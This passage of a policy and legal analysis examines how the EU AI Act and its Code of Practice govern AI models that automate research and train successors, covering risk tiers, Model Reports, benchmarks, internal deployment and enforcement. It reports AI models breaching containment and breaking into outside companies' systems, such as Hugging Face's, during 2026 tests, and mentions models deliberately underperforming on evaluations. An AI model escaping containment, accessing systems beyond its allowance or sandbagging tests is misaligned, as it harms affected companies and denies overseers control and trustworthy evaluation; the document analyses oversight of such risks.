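These tests have to resemble the model's expected use. If the company plans to run hundreds of copies with access to its code and computers, testing one copy in a chat window would not be enough. The evaluators also need a version with the fewest safeguards, and they must try to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the company searches early and finds none who are qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed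 as safe.

**Risk tiers.** Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company sets four:

1. The model can do a day of research engineering alone.
2. It can do a week.
3. It can choose and complete a three-month research project.
4. It can train a successor as capable as itself without technical help from people.

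The model has reached the second tier. Under the company's rule, a model reaches the third tier when it completes half of the three-month projects, but the company acts as if the threshold were two in ten to allow for testing errors and later improvements. With one success in ten, the model is close to that lower threshold.

The company must set out in advance, in its Safety and Security Framework, which safeguards each tier requires, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. A model can therefore reach a tier without its risk being unacceptable. The weakness is that the company also chooses the tiers. It could set the next one so high that no model would reach it for years, although it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

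Measure 1.1 requires the company to forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The company may give a range or probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. Here, it estimates a 20% chance within three months and a 60% chance within nine. If the model is speeding up the company's research, a forecast based on last year's pace will probably give too late a date.

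Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable, and it must also act if they are likely to become unacceptable soon. Because the third tier is so close, the company decides that an engineer must approve every change the model makes to training code. It then repeats the assessment with this safeguard in place.

### What the Model Report must reveal

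The company puts the results in a Model Report, along with its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. Two parts of the report directly concern models that train other models.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The imaginary company would have to disclose that its model runs experiments for the successor and grades the answers used to train it. Under Measure 7.3, the company must outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any help from other AI models or systems. It must also describe how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and any new safeguards it plans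 for them.

These provisions come closest to a direct duty to report what the recital describes. They apply even if the company considers automated research harmless, and they cover work that people direct. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's public safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol left out the model's work on the smaller Luna. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its Model Report for Sol should mention that work if Luna counts as a model with systemic risk. Otherwise, the glossary's narrow definition of "models" would exclude Luna from this part of Measure 7.1.

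But the descriptions can be general. Measure 7.3 requires only a "high-level" account, and under neither measure does the company have to state how much of its research AI does or how much faster the work has become. A single paragraph about "AI-assisted development" might satisfy a lenient reader. The public may see even less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

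The company must update the report if it later lets the model run training experiments without approval and this change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it must provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one in less than a month.

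### Company thresholds and signatories

Companies set their own tiers, and these are hard to compare. An earlier draft would have required a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the chairs removed this in March 2025 to give companies more flexibility. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for AI research in their 2025 frameworks, although companies revise these documents often.

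The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Its higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration, with roughly two years of average progress made in one year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" level at a model as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career research engineer. Its "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one threshold for AI that had roughly doubled the pace of progress and another for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

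The invented model might count as "High" at OpenAI yet fall short of Anthropic's lower threshold, because an entry-level researcher does more than well-specified engineering. With thresholds based on speed, a company could reasonably conclude that it was either above or below the threshold. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is close to a doubling threshold, but its range was wide, and the frameworks measured progress against different years.

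All three companies have signed the Code, Google DeepMind through Google. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Some of the smaller signatories may not have committed to that chapter, because it is optional for companies with no plans to build a model with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects it to show compliance by other means.

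### Whether public tests can supply the evidence

The Code's evaluations can only be as good as the available tests. *Bench-2-CoP*, an August 2025 paper by Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, examined whether popular public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (a large set of exam questions) and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods), and used a Gemini model to sort them into 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. These categories match the March draft of the Code, so they omit a capability added in the final version, serious infringement of fundamental rights.

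No questions tested automated AI research, self-replication, self-improvement or evading human oversight. Five dealt with autonomy, while about 105,000 dealt with a model's tendency to make things up. The team counted 844 questions, 0.4% of the total, as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of these were about misalignment and mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

To check the sorting, experts had labelled 597 questions by hand. The Gemini model's labels matched theirs well, scoring 0.75 for capabilities on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This check does little to confirm the zeros, because if the benchmarks contain no questions on automated research, the sample had none either and could not show whether the model would recognise one. The zeros are believable mainly because of the kind of benchmarks used, since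 an exam on school subjects would not be expected to test whether a model can train another.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the finding. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which are closer to research engineering, and acknowledged that companies also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from organisations such as METR. More suitable public tests already existed, such as METR's RE-Bench from November 2024, which gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. The study therefore shows that the standard question-and-answer benchmarks cannot support a Model Report's claims about automated research, but it does not show that companies had no way to test for it.

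The 2026 tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI come much closer to what the Code requires. Both needed experts to examine the work, and both relied on answers that the models had not seen. They are hard to reuse because newer models can learn the answers in training once they are public, as probably happened with Epoch AI's test. A company assessing its next model would therefore need a new problem.

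## Models used only inside a company, and enforcement since August 2026

A model that trains other models does most of that work inside the company that made it. But the AI Act's duties begin when a company offers a model to others or starts using a product built on it. Lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply to a model that never leaves the company.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. This can be temporary (OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it) or permanent. Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code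 or start training runs, which no customer could do.

### When the Act starts to apply

A company places a model or an AI system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system to someone else for first use, or for its own use in the EU. An AI system is a model together with the other components that let it act, such as tools and an interface.

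Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. A company that starts using a system in-house in the EU has arguably put it into service. Whether the company has also placed the system's underlying model on the market depends largely on Recital 97.

| Provision | What it provides | Effect on in-house models |
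|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Seems to leave them out |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts models and systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Exempts a few |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service | Exempts work on them before they are in use |
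| Recital 97, on integration | If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market | Brings most of them in |
| Recital 97, on internal use | The duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights | Takes some out again |
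| Recital 97, on systemic risk | Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations | May override the previous rule |

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the fullest case that the Act covers models used only inside a company. Pistillo argues that a model can do little research without computing power, access to the company's code and permission to run experiments, and that adding these makes it part of an AI system. Once the company starts using that system, it has put it into service, and under Recital 97 the model then counts as being on the market. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

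This argument relies heavily on Recital 97, which Pistillo uses to bring in models that Article 2(1) seems to leave out. Yet Pistillo rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, on scientific research, because a recital cannot override an article. The Commission could answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. Pistillo also considers a simpler reading, in which any use in a company's own business counts as use "in the course of a commercial activity". That would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words.

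### An unreleased model trains one that is sold

Suppose a company keeps model A in-house and uses it to train model B, which it sells in the EU and which carries systemic risk. The Act covers B. Article 55 extends to risks from a model's development, so even if the Act does not cover A, the company must consider how A affected B, for example whether A passed on a hidden tendency through the training data. But because this assessment is about B, it need not consider the danger that A itself poses while it works with access to the company's computers.

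The case for covering A directly is fairly strong. A works inside a system that the company has put into service, and the exclusion for purely internal processes is hard to invoke when the process produces something for customers. The company could reply that A was not "essential", since engineers could have trained B without it, only more slowly. That reply becomes less convincing as AI does more of the work.

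The company's better arguments concern timing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and A never reached it. Article 2(8) also exempts development work. Pistillo answers that Article 2(8) covers research on a model before anyone puts it to use, not research done by a model already in use. On that reading, A's training would be exempt, but the exemption would end once A started work. The company could still argue that A's work is development of B, which is not yet on the market. If a court agreed, A's work would be exempt, and the AI Office would have to rely on the duty to assess B.

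Article 2(6) is less useful to the company because its exemption requires scientific research to be the sole purpose, and Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific. Improving a training pipeline or using GPUs more efficiently would be product-oriented.

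Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a learning method discovered in basic research may later end up in a product. Under the preamble to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, technological development and privately funded research also count as scientific. Still, a company that uses A to build something it intends to sell will struggle to show that science is A's only purpose. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify.

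### Neither model leaves the company

If the company also keeps B in-house, the case for applying the exclusion for purely internal processes is much stronger, because no third party receives a product and the work may affect nobody's rights. Pistillo notes that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Read with Recital 97, however, that example must cover only internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights.

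The recital's sentence on systemic risk can be read in two ways, neither obviously wrong. It supports coverage because it provides that these models should *always* be subject to the relevant obligations. But a company could reply that the obligations become relevant only once a model is on the market, and that a model outside the Act's definition cannot be one "with systemic risk".

Much then depends on the company's plans. Few companies would pay for a series of frontier models without expecting to sell something eventually. If A and B are steps towards a later product, they may be essential to it, in which case the exclusion would not apply. But the AI Office would have to show this before the product existed, using the company's plans as evidence. A company that only wanted to run controlled experiments on whether one model can train another would have a good claim to the scientific exemption.

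Location is a further obstacle. A system goes into service when a company supplies it for its own use "in the Union", and an American company may keep both its servers and its researchers in the United States. Pistillo suggests two provisions that could still apply. Article 2(1)(b) covers users of AI systems who are located in the EU, and those users could include staff at a European office. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, and that output could include research results the company sends to that office. Both provisions concern systems, so they would apply to the model only with the help of Recital 97. A company could also avoid both by keeping its European staff away from its internal models and their results.

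The Act's coverage is therefore weakest for models used only inside a company, even though several generations of these models could train one another before any outsider saw the result. The value-chain condition in the definition of systemic risk would also be hard to meet for these models.

### A released model helps build its successor

The company's position is much weaker if the model doing the training is already on the EU market. The AI Office then does not need to rely on Recital 97. Article 55 covers risks from the model's use, and the Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which includes work inside the company. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe this work in its Model Report. Even if Article 2(8) exempts research on the successor before its release, it does not exempt the released model that carries out the research.

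The main difficulty is deciding whether the version in the laboratory is still the same model. The company may have trained it further on private code, removed its refusals and connected it to hundreds of other agents. The company could argue that this version is a separate, unreleased model, and its position would then be as uncertain as model A's.

Even if the company accepts that it is the same model, it decides for itself whether a change is serious enough to require an updated Model Report, as Kwon and Casper point out. If its staff retrain the model a little every week and give it another tool every month, each change may seem too small to require an update, although together the changes could greatly affect what the model can do.

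### How much the AI Office would learn

Kwon and Casper accept almost all of Pistillo's account of scope but draw a less reassuring conclusion. They read the Code as requiring detailed Model Reports only when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only in-house, the AI Office would mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms. It would not receive test results or a description of what the model can do.

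That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument on scope. If building a model into an in-house system counts as placing it on the market under the Act, a Model Report should be due then too. Pistillo's reading implies that signatories would have to test internal models for their ability to automate AI research before relying on them. Under Kwon and Casper's reading, the AI Office might see the results only if and when the company released the model.

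Pistillo concludes that deployment inside a company triggers the Act, with narrow exceptions. Andrš (2026) is more guarded, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The article links to the Act as amended in July 2026 and still treats the question as open, so the amendments do not seem to have settled it.

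Two American states address internal use more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper criticise both laws because the summaries leave out the underlying test data, and because neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a new review of those assessments. Still, regulators in those states receive the summaries without having to ask. The EU can demand far more detailed documents, but only if the AI Office knows or suspects that a model exists.

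### Powers and staff

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or require the provider to withdraw or recall it, but these measures would achieve little against a model that has never left the company, so the powers to demand information and evaluate models matter most for in-house models.

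The AI Office also supervises AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, would therefore probably supervise a research system that a company builds on its own model.

The office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, a figure that includes people who do not test models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, including Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within the EU of both the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

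The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026) writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for internal models because employees may be the only people who know what a model is doing.

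### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had gained access to outside companies' systems during tests. Until then, the question of whether the Act covers models used only inside a company had been mostly theoretical.

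The Commission began with informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. These were separate from the general round of requests in August. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that panel members contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and security.

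Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these events, because they happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and these models were not supposed to get out. The Commission's better argument is that some of the models were past the stage that Article 2(8) exempts. If OpenAI's staff already relied on the internal research model for their work, the company had arguably put it into service. If a model was already on the market, the company had a duty to assess the risks of using it, including in tests.

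Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies. The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission pursues the risk-assessment theory, it will have to explain how the Act applies to work that companies describe as research, and its reasoning would probably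 also affect in-house models that train other models.

None of the questions the Commission has described concerns automated AI research. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Automated AI research did come up at the special meeting of 9 October. According to the Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents and technical developments related to "monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement". The Commission's account gives no conclusions.
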